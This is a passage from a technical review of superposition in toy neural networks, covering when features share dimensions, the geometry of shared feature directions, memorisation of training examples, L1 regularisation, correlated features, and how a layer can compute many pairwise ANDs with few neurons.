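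Three equally important features in a plane give the same threshold more directly. Let each vᵢ be 1. Dropping one feature and giving each of the others its own dimension leaves a loss of κ − 1. Placing all three directions 120 degrees apart in a triangle, with the best common length, leaves a loss of 3(κ − 1)/κ. The triangle has the lower loss exactly when κ is greater than 3. When features are always active, the loss is 0.8 from dropping one and 1.33 from the triangle. At p = 0.05, where κ is 36, the losses are 35 and about 2.9.

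At κ = 3, the two sums in the loss have equal weight. If the features are also equally important, the loss is twice the squared distance between WᵀW and the identity matrix. The previous section showed that a linear network gains nothing from overlap under this loss. Higher kurtosis gives more weight to each feature's own response than to the false products, which makes some overlap worthwhile.

Kurtosis also determines how much two features can differ in importance and still share dimensions. In this model, the features that share all have importances within a factor of (κ − 1)/2 of one another. This factor is 8.5 at p = 0.1 and 89.5 at p = 0.01.

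### How far the threshold applies

The phase diagram for the squaring network partly resembles that of the ReLU reconstruction model of Elhage and colleagues. In the squaring network, a feature's capacity goes from 0 to 1 as its importance grows, with a sudden jump if the kurtosis is below 3 and continuously if it is above 3. Scherlis and colleagues found that the ReLU model differs in having a large region where the capacity stays near 1/2, because the features form opposite pairs.

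The two models also represent very important features differently. Suppose six features share three dimensions, and five of them have importance 1. In the squaring network, the sixth feature always gets its own dimension if its importance is at least 2.5, however sparse the features are. In the ReLU reconstruction model, features can keep sharing even when they are orders of magnitude more important than the others. This is probably because six features fit into three dimensions as opposite pairs. Giving one feature its own dimension leaves five features for two dimensions, so some of them must overlap positively or be dropped, which causes errors even when only one feature is active. With five dimensions for the six features, giving one its own dimension causes much less error, and the ReLU model does so for very important features.

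The value 3 is therefore specific to a task with independent features centred on zero and a squared error. We can't use it to predict the sparsity at which features in another network will start to share dimensions. The argument about marginal benefit is more general, but it also describes the best possible weights, which are not necessarily the ones that training finds.

### From partial to full representation

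In the squaring network, equally important features with a kurtosis above 3 all receive the same capacity, m/n. The ReLU reconstruction model can treat features unequally even when nothing in the data distinguishes them, as Guo and colleagues found in the experiments with 10,000 features described in the previous section. A narrow layer splits the features into two groups. Some have directions with lengths of order 1, while the rest have directions with lengths close to zero. The biases split in the same way. Guo and colleagues call this partial representation. As the layer gets wider, more features join the first group, until all the directions have nearly the same length, which is called full representation.

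Even a network that represents only some of the features uses superposition. If it stores just m features, it can always add another in the direction opposite to an existing one. As with two features in one dimension, the benefit is proportional to p and the harm to p², so stopping at m features is never optimal when p is small. In a narrow layer, however, the noise from additional features makes it better to stop before every feature has a direction.

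Guo and colleagues define the critical width as the smallest m at which the lengths form a single group. They estimate that it grows in proportion to k log(n/k), where k is the average number of active features. With n = 10,000 and k = 50, k log(n/k) is about 265, so the estimated critical width is a constant times 265. In their trained networks, the critical width grew as predicted.

The loss behaves differently on the two sides. Well below the critical width, most of it comes from dropped features. The average loss per feature is about 1.33k/n, so it doubles when twice as many features are active and hardly depends on the width. Well above the critical width, interference causes the loss, which is approximately

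(2/3) k² log(n/k) / (mn).

Doubling the width then halves the loss, and doubling the number of active features nearly quadruples it. The factors 1.33 and 2/3 arise because the values in these experiments are spread evenly between 0 and 2.

The fraction of represented features rises steadily to 1 as the width grows, whereas the small phase diagrams show jumps. Each feature at a given width is still either close to zero or clearly represented, but the overall change looks smooth because the layer contains thousands of features.

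When some features are active more often than others, the network represents the frequent ones first. Representing all the features then requires a wider layer than if they were equally frequent and the same number were active on average. But the loss is lower, because frequent features get a larger share of the dimensions and receive less interference.

### Small training sets

The results so far assume an unlimited supply of new training inputs. When a network trains on a small fixed set, it can store the individual examples instead of the features. Henighan, Carter and colleagues studied this in *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent* (2023), using the same ReLU model, usually with two hidden dimensions. Their inputs had 10,000 equally important features, each active with probability 0.001, and they rescaled every input to length one. They varied the number of training examples,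 T.

For small T, the directions of the 10,000 features form a disorderly cloud, but the hidden vectors of the training examples are the corners of a regular polygon with T sides. The network in effect represents each example as a feature. This suits the training data because the network processes only one example at a time, so two stored examples never interfere by being active together. The examples also barely overlap in the input. Each has about ten active features, and two random examples share on average only 10,000 × 0.001² = 0.01 active features. With unlimited numerical precision, the ReLU model can memorise any number of perpendicular examples of equal length using two hidden dimensions.

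For large T, the network stores five of the features as a pentagon and largely ignores the others. At intermediate T, neither the features nor the examples form a clear pattern, and the error on new inputs rises before it falls again. Researchers call this double descent. It often occurs with noisy labels, but here the target is exactly the input, so the labels have no noise. Henighan and colleagues attribute the unavoidable error to compressing 10,000 features into two dimensions.

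Adam Jermyn, an AI alignment researcher, repeated the experiment in a comment published with the paper. He found the same three regimes, but his networks started to store features at about 20,000 examples instead of 5,000, and neither he nor the original researchers could explain the difference. This threshold moved when he changed how often features were active, but not when he changed the weight decay, a penalty on large weights. Networks with very different sparsity all began to learn features once each feature had appeared roughly ten times in the training set. At p = 0.001 this is about 10,000 examples, between the two reported values. The pattern was less clear in networks with more hidden dimensions.

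A network can also store features and individual training examples at once. When Jermyn repeated one example five times in a training set of 30,000, the network stored four features and that example, which took the place of a fifth feature. So a direction in a trained network may represent a repeated training example, even if the network has learned general features from the rest of the data.

### A ReLU on the hidden layer

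In the reconstruction model, the hidden layer is linear, so nothing makes features line up with individual neurons. To study neurons, Elhage and colleagues added a second ReLU:

h = ReLU(Wx),  x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b).

Hidden activations can no longer be negative, so two features can't share a neuron by using opposite signs. A feature with a negative weight would leave the neuron at zero.

They trained this model with ten features and five neurons, giving feature i an importance of 0.75^i. Because such small networks are hard to train, they trained 1,000 for each setting they show and kept the one with the lowest loss. As the features become sparser, more neurons respond to several features instead of just one.

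| Probability p that a feature is active | Features with their own neuron | Other stored features |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 or more | 5 | none |
| about 0.2 to 0.5 | 3 | 3 features on 2 neurons |
| 0.15 | 2 | 5 features on 3 neurons |
| 0.12 | 1 | 6 features on 4 neurons |
| 0.05 to 0.08 | none | 8 features on 5 neurons |
| 0.04 or less | none | 10 features, each on a pair of neurons |

When three features share two neurons, the two activations form a kind of binary code for them. In the sparsest case, each feature corresponds to a pair of neurons, and five neurons form ten pairs. A network can have both monosemantic and polysemantic neurons, with the most important features on the monosemantic ones.

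The model is seriously flawed because its task is to copy the input, and the hidden ReLU doesn't help with copying. The ReLU only restricts which codes the network can use, so the network learns to avoid its effect. If the hidden layer has its own biases, training makes them positive, which keeps the neurons above zero, where a ReLU is linear. If there are no hidden biases but enough features, the network imitates a bias by averaging over many of them. The interesting results are therefore limited to small networks that can't avoid the ReLU. In later experiments, Elhage and colleagues gave the network a task that requires the hidden ReLU.

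The direction of the shift also depends on the model. Sparsity helps a network share neurons in the copying task, but in other models it can make it easier for a neuron to pick out one feature. In *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* (2022), Adam Jermyn, Evan Hubinger and Nicholas Schiefer used networks whose inputs already combine sparse features in fewer dimensions than there are features. These networks became more polysemantic as features became more frequent, with no sign of a sharp transition, and almost no monosemantic neurons remained at high frequencies. A plausible explanation is that a neuron has to separate a feature from others that overlap with it in the input, which gets harder when more of them are active.

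### Polysemantic neurons by chance

All the explanations so far involve a shortage of dimensions or neurons. In *What Causes Polysemanticity?*, a 2024 workshop paper, Lecomte and colleagues show that a neuron can end up representing several unrelated features even when there are enough neurons for every feature to have its own. They call this incidental polysemanticity.

One ReLU reconstruction model had at least as many neurons as features and was trained on inputs with one active feature at a time. Its training included L1 regularization, a penalty proportional to the sum of the absolute values of the hidden activations. In this model, training increases a feature's weights in proportion to their current size, while the penalty reduces every nonzero weight at the same constant rate. Large weights therefore grow and small ones shrink to zero, until the feature is left with a single neuron.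 This is usually the neuron for which the feature's initial random weight was largest.

Two features have their largest starting weights on the same neuron with probability 1/m. If these weights have the same sign, the features interfere, and training pushes one of them off the neuron. If the weights have opposite signs, the output ReLU removes the interference, and both features stay. There are about n²/2 pairs of features, and half of the collisions have opposite signs, so the expected number of polysemantic neurons is about

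(n²/2) × (1/m) × (1/2) = n²/(4m).

With 256 features, the formula predicts 64 polysemantic neurons in a network of 256 neurons, and still predicts 4 in a network of 4,096. Networks in this size range followed the formula fairly closely.

The two features on such a neuron have opposite directions, like the pairs in the phase diagrams, but they share the neuron only because of the random starting weights. The network could have given each feature its own neuron with the same reconstruction error, whereas in the phase diagrams it has to drop a feature or make two share a dimension.

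The result depends on each input having at most one active feature. If the two features in a pair were sometimes active together, they would cancel, and training would favor separating them. Unrelated features rarely occur together in practice, so this effect might be weak, but the experiment with one feature at a time doesn't measure how weak it would have to be for the result to hold.

### What L1 regularization does and costs

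L1 regularization helps to produce polysemantic neurons in the experiments of Lecomte and colleagues, but Elhage and colleagues propose the same penalty as a way to remove superposition. They report that adding λ‖h‖₁ to the loss, where ‖h‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the hidden activations, easily eliminates superposition in their toy models but raises the reconstruction loss.

They interpret the penalty as removing features below a certain importance, especially ones that don't line up with a neuron. A small calculation illustrates this. Suppose a sparse yes-or-no feature has a direction of length s along a single neuron's axis. When it is active, its reconstruction error and penalty add up to

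I(1 − s²)² + λs,

compared with an error of I if the network drops it and outputs zero. Some length s makes storing the feature worthwhile only if I is greater than about 0.92λ. If the same direction is spread evenly over four neurons, its absolute activations add up to 2s, so the feature must be twice as important to survive. The penalty therefore favours features that line up with neurons and drops the least important ones.

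However, the penalty doesn't give the network a reason to separate two features that point in opposite directions along the same axis, because each feature's penalty is the same as it would be on its own neuron. This is why such pairs can survive in Lecomte and colleagues' experiments.

Removing superposition is likely to hurt performance substantially when a model benefits from many sparse features. The network can no longer use the information in each feature that the penalty removes, and it may need many more neurons to perform as well without superposition. But Elhage and colleagues expect that using a weak penalty to reduce superposition slightly would barely affect performance, because a well-trained network is at a minimum of its loss, where the slope is zero.

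Adding neurons can also avoid part of the trade-off. Jermyn, Hubinger and Schiefer gave their toy models enough neurons to make sharing unnecessary, and found a way to initialise and train them that made the neurons monosemantic. They conclude that, at least in some limits, monosemanticity may not reduce performance, though their networks still needed the extra neurons.

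## How are the shared feature directions arranged?

When features are equally important and equally sparse, the ReLU model tends to place their directions at the corners of small regular shapes, such as triangles, tetrahedra and pentagons. Elhage and colleagues found these shapes by measuring what fraction of a dimension each feature occupies.

### Feature dimensionality

They call this fraction the feature dimensionality and define it as

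Dᵢ = ‖wᵢ‖² / Σⱼ (ŵᵢ · wⱼ)²,

where ŵᵢ is wᵢ rescaled to length one and the sum includes feature i itself. The numerator measures how strongly the network represents the feature, and the denominator measures how much all the features extend along its direction. Multiplying both by ‖wᵢ‖² gives

Dᵢ = ‖wᵢ‖⁴ / Σⱼ (wᵢ · wⱼ)²,

which is how Scherlis and colleagues define the capacity of the previous section. Dimensionality and capacity are therefore the same quantity, and the values for a whole layer add up to at most m.

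For two opposite directions of length one, the denominator is 1² + (−1)² = 2, so each feature has D = 1/2. In a regular pentagon, each direction has an inner product of 0.309 with each of its two neighbours and −0.809 with each of the other two. The denominator is then 1 + 2 × 0.309² + 2 × 0.809² = 2.5, so D = 2/5. Lengthening all five directions by the same factor doesn't change D.

If the features are independent and have equal variance, D is also the squared correlation between a feature's value and its readout before the bias and the ReLU. This is why a linear readout of an opposite pair had an R² of 0.5 in the earlier example. The ReLU readout did much better, so a low D doesn't mean the network recovers a feature badly.

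### A few preferred fractions

Elhage and colleagues trained models with n = 400 equally important features and m = 30 dimensions, at many levels of sparsity. They first calculated the average number of dimensions per feature by dividing m by the sum of the squared lengths ‖wᵢ‖². This sum is roughly the number of features represented. As the features became sparser, the average fell, but it stayed near 1 and then near 1/2 over wide ranges of sparsity. At 1/2, the features formed opposite pairs, so 30 dimensions held about 60 features.

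The values of D for individual features showed more structure. Instead of spreading evenly between 0 and 1, they clustered at a few fractions, each of which matches a shape:

| Shape | Features | Dimensions | D per feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tetrahedron | 4 | 3 | 3/4 |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 | 2/3 |
| Opposite pair | 2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Pentagon | 5 | 2 | 2/5 |
| Square antiprism | 8 | 3 | 3/8 |

A square antiprism is a cube with its top face turned by 45 degrees. There was also a cluster at 0, for dropped features. Elhage and colleagues would have expected another at 1, for features with their own dimension. But when equally important features are always active, nothing favours the directions of single features over mixtures of them, so the network learns arbitrary directions.

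### Points on a sphere

The Thomson problem asks how to place a given number of electrons on a sphere so that their mutual repulsion is as small as possible. The loss on inputs with one active feature leads to a similar problem. Suppose all importances are 1, all biases are 0, and a fixed number of features have directions of length one while the rest have length zero. The feature benefit is then constant, and only the interference depends on the arrangement:

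Σᵢ≠ⱼ ReLU(wᵢ · wⱼ)².

The directions are points on a sphere in m dimensions, and minimising this sum spreads them out. Two points add to the sum only if they are less than 90 degrees apart, unlike electrons, which repel each other at any distance.

Several of the shapes in the table are known solutions to the Thomson problem. The square antiprism is the most telling match, because it is the solution for eight points even though the cube is much more familiar. The solution for five points is a triangular bipyramid, with three points around the equator and one at each pole. Elhage and colleagues found features at D = 2/3 and D = 1/2 together, and no cluster at 3/5, the value each feature would have if all five shared the three dimensions equally. The three features on the equator lie in a plane perpendicular to the axis through the poles, so they don't overlap with the two at the poles. Each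 group therefore has the dimensionality it would have alone, and the total is 3 × 2/3 + 2 × 1/2 = 3.

Mathematicians call a shape built this way, from smaller shapes in perpendicular subspaces, a tegum product. Elhage and colleagues suggest that solutions in many dimensions are often products of solutions in one, two and three dimensions. This would explain why a model with 30 dimensions contains such small shapes.

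### Why perpendicular blocks?

Part of the explanation comes from the proof that the dimensionalities add up to at most m. Let F = WWᵀ, so that the denominator of Dᵢ is wᵢᵀFwᵢ. If the directions span all m dimensions, F has an inverse, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

‖wᵢ‖⁴ ≤ (wᵢᵀFwᵢ)(wᵢᵀF⁻¹wᵢ), and therefore Dᵢ ≤ wᵢᵀF⁻¹wᵢ.

The right-hand side is called the leverage of feature i. The leverages of all the features add up to the trace of F⁻¹F, which is m, so the dimensionalities add up to at most m.

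The total reaches m only if every nonzero wᵢ is an eigenvector of F, meaning that F stretches it without turning it. Eigenvectors of F with different eigenvalues are perpendicular, so a layer that uses all its capacity must divide its features into perpendicular blocks, one for each eigenvalue. Within a block, the directions form a tight frame, which covers every direction of its subspace equally. Scherlis and colleagues proved this, and *Spectral Superposition* (Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) derived it again from the eigenvalues of F. Ivanov and colleagues also trained 3,200 ReLU models with 1,024 features, 16 to 512 dimensions, and varying sparsity. The dimensionalities added up to approximately m throughout, with slightly more slack when features were very sparse.

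However, using all the capacity doesn't force the blocks to be small. Scherlis and colleagues show that a single block can divide m dimensions among its features in any proportions, as long as no feature gets more than one dimension. Their squaring network does this, with one large block for all the features that share dimensions. Even thirty opposite pairs of unit vectors, with each pair perpendicular to the others, form one block under the theorem, because they all have the eigenvalue 2. The same is true of any other tight frame of 60 unit vectors in 30 dimensions.

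The small shapes must therefore come from the loss. In the ReLU model, perpendicular groups reduce the chance that several active features interfere with the same readout. Scherlis and colleagues suggest that separate blocks have another advantage because the lengths of their directions can be scaled independently, whereas in one large block the capacities determine the relative lengths. Independent scaling seems to help the ReLU model but makes no difference to the squaring network. The drawback is that the capacities within each block have to add up to a whole number.

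A layer is also easier to interpret when its blocks are small, because a rotation of the space can then make each neuron respond to only a few features. In a large block, neurons mix many features under any rotation.

### How small can the overlaps be?

For n directions of length one in m < n dimensions, the total squared overlap satisfies

Σᵢ≠ⱼ (wᵢ · wⱼ)² ≥ n(n − m)/m.

To see why, consider the matrix WᵀW of all inner products. Its diagonal entries are all 1, so its eigenvalues add up to n, and at most m of them are nonzero. The sum of their squares is therefore at least n²/m, with equality when m eigenvalues are equal and the rest are zero. This sum equals the sum of the squares of all the matrix entries, so subtracting the n diagonal ones leaves at least n(n − m)/m for the off-diagonal entries.

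For five directions in a plane, the bound is 5 × 3/2 = 7.5. The regular pentagon reaches it, because each feature's squared overlaps with the other four sum to 1.5. In general, a set of directions reaches the bound exactly when it forms a tight frame.

Dividing by the number of ordered pairs, n(n − 1), gives a lower bound on the average squared overlap. The worst pair must be at least as bad as the average, which leads to the Welch bound:

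maxᵢ≠ⱼ |wᵢ · wⱼ| ≥ √((n − m) / (m(n − 1))).

Reaching this bound is harder because every pair must overlap by the same amount. Ivanitskiy and colleagues call a set that reaches it an equiangular tight frame. Three directions at 120 degrees form one, and their overlaps of 1/2 match the bound. The pentagon's worst overlap is 0.81, above its bound of 0.61.

Neither bound accounts for the sign of an overlap, which is crucial for a ReLU readout. Sixty features in 30 dimensions have a total squared overlap of at least 60. Thirty opposite pairs reach this minimum, but so do thirty pairs in which both features have the same direction. No decoder can distinguish two features that share a direction, whereas the ReLU recovers opposite pairs perfectly when only one feature is active at a time. The opposite pairs are also as far as possible from the Welch bound, since their largest overlap has size 1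 and the bound is 0.13.

### Are trained arrangements special?

Random directions come close to the minimum total overlap, so a small total does not show that training has found an efficient arrangement. For n random unit vectors in m dimensions, the average total is n(n − 1)/m, which is 8% above the minimum for 400 directions in 30 dimensions.

In *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*, Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026) measured the average squared interference of the best linear readout for each set of n feature directions in m dimensions. They divided it by (n − m)/(m(n − 1)), the smallest value any set could achieve. This ratio equals 1 exactly when all the features have the same leverage, m/n. Seven random sets had ratios between 1.0000 and 1.0005.

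Borobia and colleagues then measured 40 published weight matrices, 24 from sparse autoencoders trained on language models and 16 from the layers of a language model. All were further from the minimum than random sets of the same shape, with ratios from 1.0055 to 1.2018. To test whether autoencoder training causes this excess, they compared autoencoders trained on a language model with others trained on a randomly initialised copy of it. The ratios for the random copy were only 1.0038 to 1.0065, lower than those for the trained model in all ten layers. So the excess seems to reflect what the language model had learned, although this comparison rests on a single model.

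In small networks trained to recover sparse yes-or-no features, the ratio depended strongly on the loss. With a loss based on fourth powers of the errors, it was between 1.0001 and 1.0006. With squared errors, it was between 18 and 33, because some features had much shorter directions than others. Untrained random directions had ratios of at most 1.02, so a ratio near 1 does not distinguish a trained arrangement from a random one.

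Networks trained on fourth powers did outperform random directions in a worst-case test. At a width of 200, a linear readout with a threshold could identify every feature when up to about 8 were active, compared with about 6 for random directions. The relative advantage was smaller in wider networks.

### When one feature is different

The regular shapes depend on all features being alike. Elhage and colleagues started with five equally important features, each active with probability 0.05, which formed a pentagon in two dimensions. They then changed the probability for one feature to see how the shape would change.

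The other four features moved away from the feature when it was active more often and closer when it was active less often, which stretched or shrank the pentagon. Below a certain probability, the pentagon changed to two opposite pairs, and the rare feature's direction had length zero. This change is sudden, like those in the phase diagrams of the previous section, because the losses of the two arrangements cross at this point.

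Gradient descent has particular difficulty with models that have only two hidden dimensions, so Elhage and colleagues trained each one several times and kept the solution with the lowest loss. The discarded solutions also showed how the loss of each arrangement continued past the point where the losses cross.

### Features that occur together

Elhage and colleagues also tried features that are not independent. In a correlated set, all the features are active on the same inputs, although their values differ. In an anticorrelated set, at most one feature is active at a time.

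"Toy Models of Superposition" describes how the arrangement of correlated features depends on the available room. With enough room, training makes their directions perpendicular and tends to put them in separate blocks. With less room, it places the directions close together, so that their interference is positive. With even less, it merges them into one direction that represents only their principal component, which is (a + b)/√2 for two features a and b. Anticorrelated features tend to overlap, especially by pointing in opposite directions.

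A calculation for two equally important features in one dimension helps to explain this order. Each feature is active with probability p, its active values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the biases are zero. The features can have opposite weights, 1 and −1, or the same weight, 1/√2. The expected losses are as follows.

| The features are active | Opposite weights | Same weight |
|---|---|---|
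| never together | 0 | p/3 |
| independently | p²/3 | p/3 − p²/4 |
| always together | p/3 | p/12 |

Opposite weights cause no error if the two features are never active together. If they are always active together, opposite weights make them cancel every time, which is no better than dropping one. Giving them the same weight preserves their sum and discards only their difference, so the loss is a quarter as large.

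Sparsity also affects whether features merge. Elhage and colleagues trained models on three correlated pairs of features. When the features were very sparse, their six directions formed a hexagon, with the two features of each pair side by side. As the features became denser, each pair gradually merged into its principal component, and with very dense features the solution was the same as PCA.

In a larger model with two correlated sets of features, the directions within each set were nearly perpendicular, even though the model as a whole used superposition. If real networks arrange features this way, researchers could use methods such as PCA on a narrow range of inputs where only one set is active. But Elhage and colleagues warn that analyzing a narrow range wouldn't be enough for safety claims, which have to cover all inputs.

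Correlations between features also affect whether separately trained networks arrange them alike. If networks grouped features at random, researchers could detect polysemantic neurons by comparing networks. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) compares the angles between class directions in ten networks for each setting. The correlation between two networks' angles averaged about 0.17 for uncorrelated inputs, 0.25 to 0.47 for inputs correlated in pairs, and 0.80 to 0.92 for inputs with correlations across all of them. Since features in real data are correlated, different networks may well share many of the same overlaps.

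### When interference helps

Correlated features can also help each other. Prieto and colleagues trained the ReLU model on text from Wikipedia. Each input recorded which of 10,000 common words appeared in a passage, so the features had realistic correlations but were still known exactly.

Words connected with the Beatles show how interference can help. When the input contained only one such word, the network barely reconstructed it. In real passages, "Beatles" and the surnames of the band members had R² values above 0.5, because related words raised their readouts. In 81% of the test passages containing "Beatles", the network reconstructed the word better than when it appeared alone. When the related words appeared without "Beatles", negative biases and the ReLU removed the false signal for it.

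With 200 dimensions, the directions formed clusters of related words, such as sports terms and proper names. The clusters were weaker with 800 dimensions but returned when Prieto and colleagues added weight decay, which penalizes large weights. One reason is that relying on correlations requires smaller weights than using the ReLU to filter out interference. Filtering requires a direction of length about 1 for each represented feature, so the squared lengths add up to roughly the number of features. The squared lengths add up to only m if the network instead projects the data onto the m directions in which it varies most.

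The directions for the twelve months formed a circle, because months tend to appear in the same passages as their neighbours in the calendar. A linear decoder recovered the months with an R² of 0.98, although none of their directions was perpendicular to the others. But in the model with 800 dimensions, while a linear readout was enough to reach an R² of 0.5 for the 522 most frequent words, another 4,073 words needed a nonlinear one.

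This seems to conflict with the first preference that Elhage and colleagues found, which was for perpendicular directions. Prieto and colleagues attribute the difference to the data. In the earlier experiments with correlated pairs, every principal component carried a lot of the variation, so PCA could only merge the two features of a pair. In text, relatively few components capture much of the variation, and the network can use them to reconstruct many words at once. Prieto and colleagues don't have a complete theory of when a network relies on correlations and when it filters out interference.

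A circle or cluster of directions also doesn't prove that features occur together. Prieto and colleagues trained another network to predict the direction from one American city to another. The data contained no correlations between cities, but the learned city vectors contained a map of the country. The task required the cities' coordinates, which the network stored as two continuous quantities, so the map doesn't require superposition.

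### Jumps during training

The arrangement often changes abruptly during training. Elhage and colleagues tracked the dimensionality of each feature in a model whose features all ended up in opposite pairs. The values hardly moved for long stretches, then some features jumped to a different value or swapped places with others. The loss dropped suddenly at the same moments. They suspect that the smooth loss curves of larger models consist of many small jumps like these.

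In another experiment, a model with three dimensions trained on two correlated sets of three features went through several stages. Each stage changed the geometry of the feature directions and matched a distinct part of the loss curve. The model first learned a linear solution similar to PCA and then moved to a better nonlinear one. It usually finished with the six directions pointing to the corners of an octahedron, which form three opposite pairs on perpendicular axes. Each pair contained one feature from each set, so correlated features were perpendicular. The route varied between runs, and some skipped intermediate stages.

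Work by Chen and colleagues suggests why training pauses between jumps. They proved that, in models with two hidden dimensions, regular polygons are critical points of the loss, where its slope is zero. Gradient descent slows near such a point, even if a better arrangement exists elsewhere. They also found that training tends to move from simple arrangements with high loss to more complex ones with lower loss.

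Elhage and colleagues expected real networks to have superposition and a mixture of monosemantic and polysemantic neurons. They were much less sure about the shapes and the jumps during training. The geometry seemed to them "too elegant to be true", and they thought there was a good chance that at least part of it was specific to the toy model.

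## How can a layer compute more functions than it has neurons?

A layer can compute more functions than it has neurons if each neuron contributes to many functions and the readout for each function combines several neurons. This works only when few features are active at once. Elhage and colleagues found this kind of sharing in a small trained network. Hänni and colleagues designed networks that share neurons much more heavily, and studied how wide these networks must be as the number of features grows.

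### Absolute values with too few neurons

Since a hidden ReLU doesn't help with copying, Elhage and colleagues also trained a network to output the absolute value of each feature. This requires a nonlinear step, and two ReLU neurons can do it exactly for one feature:

|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x).

The features were sparse as before, but their active values now lay between −1 and 1. The network had separate weights for its two steps:

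h = ReLU(W₁x),  y = ReLU(W₂h + b).

With three features and six neurons, training produced the obvious solution, in which each feature had one neuron for its positive values and one for its negative values.

They then tried 100 features with only 40 neurons, which is enough for 20 features without sharing neurons. Feature i had an importance of 0.8^i, so the first 20 features carried about 99% of the total importance and the network could have done well by ignoring the rest. With dense features, each neuron represented a single feature. But when the features were sparse enough, the network represented more features than it had neurons. We can't tell from the loss how much this helped, because making the features sparser also changes the task.

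As in the copying task, intermediate sparsity produced a mixture of monosemantic and polysemantic neurons. Many neurons had a large weight for one primary feature and smaller weights for one or more secondary features. The strongest activations of such a neuron come almost entirely from its primary feature, and the weaker ones come from a mixture. Elhage and colleagues point out that neurons in language models also often seem to have a clear meaning if we examine only the inputs that activate them most.

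### How two features share a neuron

In one network with only a little superposition, Elhage and colleagues traced how the sharing worked. They found two instances of a pattern that they call asymmetric superposition. Suppose a neuron has input weights of 2 for feature a and −1/2 for feature b, so that its activation is

h = ReLU(2a − b/2).

The neuron responds when a is positive or b is negative. Its output weights are the reciprocals of its input weights' magnitudes, 1/2 for the absolute value of a and 2 for the absolute value of b.

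| Active feature | h | Added to the output for a | Added to the output for b |
|---|---|---|---|
| a = 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| b = −1 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1 |

Each feature produces the correct value of 1 on its own output, but b also adds a false signal of 1/4 to the output for a, while a adds one of 4 to the output for b. If the input weights were 1 and −1 and both output weights were 1, each feature would add a false signal of 1 to the other's output.

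The unequal weights alone would be a bad choice, because an error of 4 adds a lot to the loss. But a second neuron responds to positive values of a and has a strong negative weight on the output for b. If it subtracts at least 4 when a is 1, the total for b is zero or negative, and the output ReLU returns zero, which is correct when b is absent. The second neuron turns positive interference into negative interference, which the ReLU can remove.

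The circuit makes errors when both features are active. Suppose a and b are both 1, a third neuron supplies the positive side of b, and the inhibiting neuron subtracts exactly 4. The shared neuron's activation is 1.5, which adds 3 to the output for b. The third neuron adds 1 and the inhibiting neuron subtracts 4, so the output for b is 0 instead of 1. The output for a is 0.75. These errors are rare if the features are sparse.

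This pattern uses two neurons to compute the positive side of a and the negative side of b, the same number needed without sharing. It therefore saves neurons only if at least one of them also serves other features. A few weights in the traced network don't fit the pattern, and Elhage and colleagues believe these weights act as small conditional biases.

### The universal AND

The absolute-value network shows that training can produce shared neurons, but not how many functions a layer of a given width can compute. Hänni and colleagues studied this question with a task called universal AND. The input consists of n yes-or-no features, at most k of which are active, and the layer has to compute the AND of every pair. The straightforward solution uses one neuron per pair, which takes 499,500 neurons for 1,000 features.

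A layer counts as having computed an AND if some fixed linear readout of its activations is within ε of the correct value, 0 or 1, on every allowed input. Hänni and colleagues call this an ε-linear representation. This is a stricter standard than in the reconstruction models, where a ReLU cleaned up each readout and only the average error mattered. The readouts don't count as neurons. A later layer can build the readouts it needs into its input weights, without computing one for every pair.

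The shared solution connects each neuron to a random subset of the inputs, including each input with probability q. Every connection has weight 1, and every neuron has a bias of −1. If c of a neuron's inputs are active, its activation is c − 1, or zero if c is 0, so the neuron is active only when at least two of its inputs are. To read the AND of two features, we average the activations of all the neurons connected to both.

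With n = 1,000 features, m = 10,000 neurons and q = 0.05, each neuron has about 50 inputs and contributes to about 1,250 pairs. The two features in each pair share about 10,000 × 0.05² = 25 neurons.

Consider the pair "French" and "dog". If these are the only active features, all 25 neurons have an activation of 1, and so does their average. Now suppose that French is active together with "date" and there is no dog. Of the 25 neurons, only those that are also connected to "date" respond. There are about 25 × 0.05 = 1.25 of them, so the false reading is about 0.05 on average. More active features increase the readings:

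| Active features | Correct value | Average reading |
|---|---|---|
| French and dog | 1 | 1 |
| French and 1 unrelated feature | 0 | 0.05 |
| 2 unrelated features | 0 | 0.0025 |
| French, dog and 8 unrelated features | 1 | 1.4 |
| French and 9 unrelated features | 0 | 0.45 |
| 10 unrelated features | 0 | 0.10 |

The readings are never too low, because unrelated features can only add to a neuron's activation. But they add more as more features become active. With French and 20 unrelated features active, the average false reading reaches 1, the same as the reading for French and a dog alone. The method therefore depends on a low k.

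These figures are averages over the random connections, and some cases are much worse. Some pairs have far fewer than 25 neurons in common, and some third features connect to many of those neurons. There are about 500 million ways to combine a pair with one unrelated feature. If we approximate the overlaps by Poisson distributions, we expect about 60 of these combinations to give a false reading of 0.5 or more. The layer uses only a fiftieth of the neurons of the plain solution, but it doesn't satisfy the definition for any small ε.

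### From an average to a guarantee

To satisfy the definition, the layer needs more neurons and a connection probability that falls as it gets wider. Hänni and colleagues set

q = (log n)² / √m.

Each pair of features then shares about mq² = (log n)⁴ neurons, whatever the width, which is enough to ensure that no pair has too few. Three given features share about mq³ = (log n)⁶/√m neurons, a number that shrinks as the layer gets wider. The false reading from each unrelated feature is the second number divided by the first, which is again q.

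For fixed k and ε, the required width is at most on the order of (log n)⁸/ε². This grows more slowly than any power of n, although the number of ANDs grows like n². At this width, some choice of connections works for every allowed input, because random connections fail on any one input with a probability that shrinks faster than any power of 1/n, and there are only about nᵏ inputs with k active features.

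The formula describes growth and is little help in choosing a layer's size. Shi and colleagues calculate that (log₂ n)⁸ is about 2.5 × 10¹⁰ for a million features, compared with 5 × 10¹¹ pairs. For 1,000 features it is about 100 million, roughly 200 times the number of neurons in the plain solution. Ignoring constant factors, the formula's value falls below the number of pairs only at around 100,000 features.

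The same method works for an AND of r features if the bias is −(r − 1) and the connection probability is higher. Other logical functions are weighted sums of ANDs, so a single layer can make them readable too. For example, "exactly one of x₁ and x₂" (XOR) equals x₁ + x₂ − 2(x₁ AND x₂). However, a function built from L successive steps can require ANDs of up to 2ᴸ features, so the width grows exponentially with L. Longer computations therefore take fewer neurons when they are spread over several layers.

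### Inputs that are already in superposition

So far each input feature has had its own coordinate. Inside a network, a layer often receives features that earlier layers have compressed into fewer dimensions. To connect a neuron to a set of such features, we can add their directions and use the sum as the neuron's input weights. The neuron then receives interference from every active feature whose direction overlaps with this sum, even if the feature isn't in its set.

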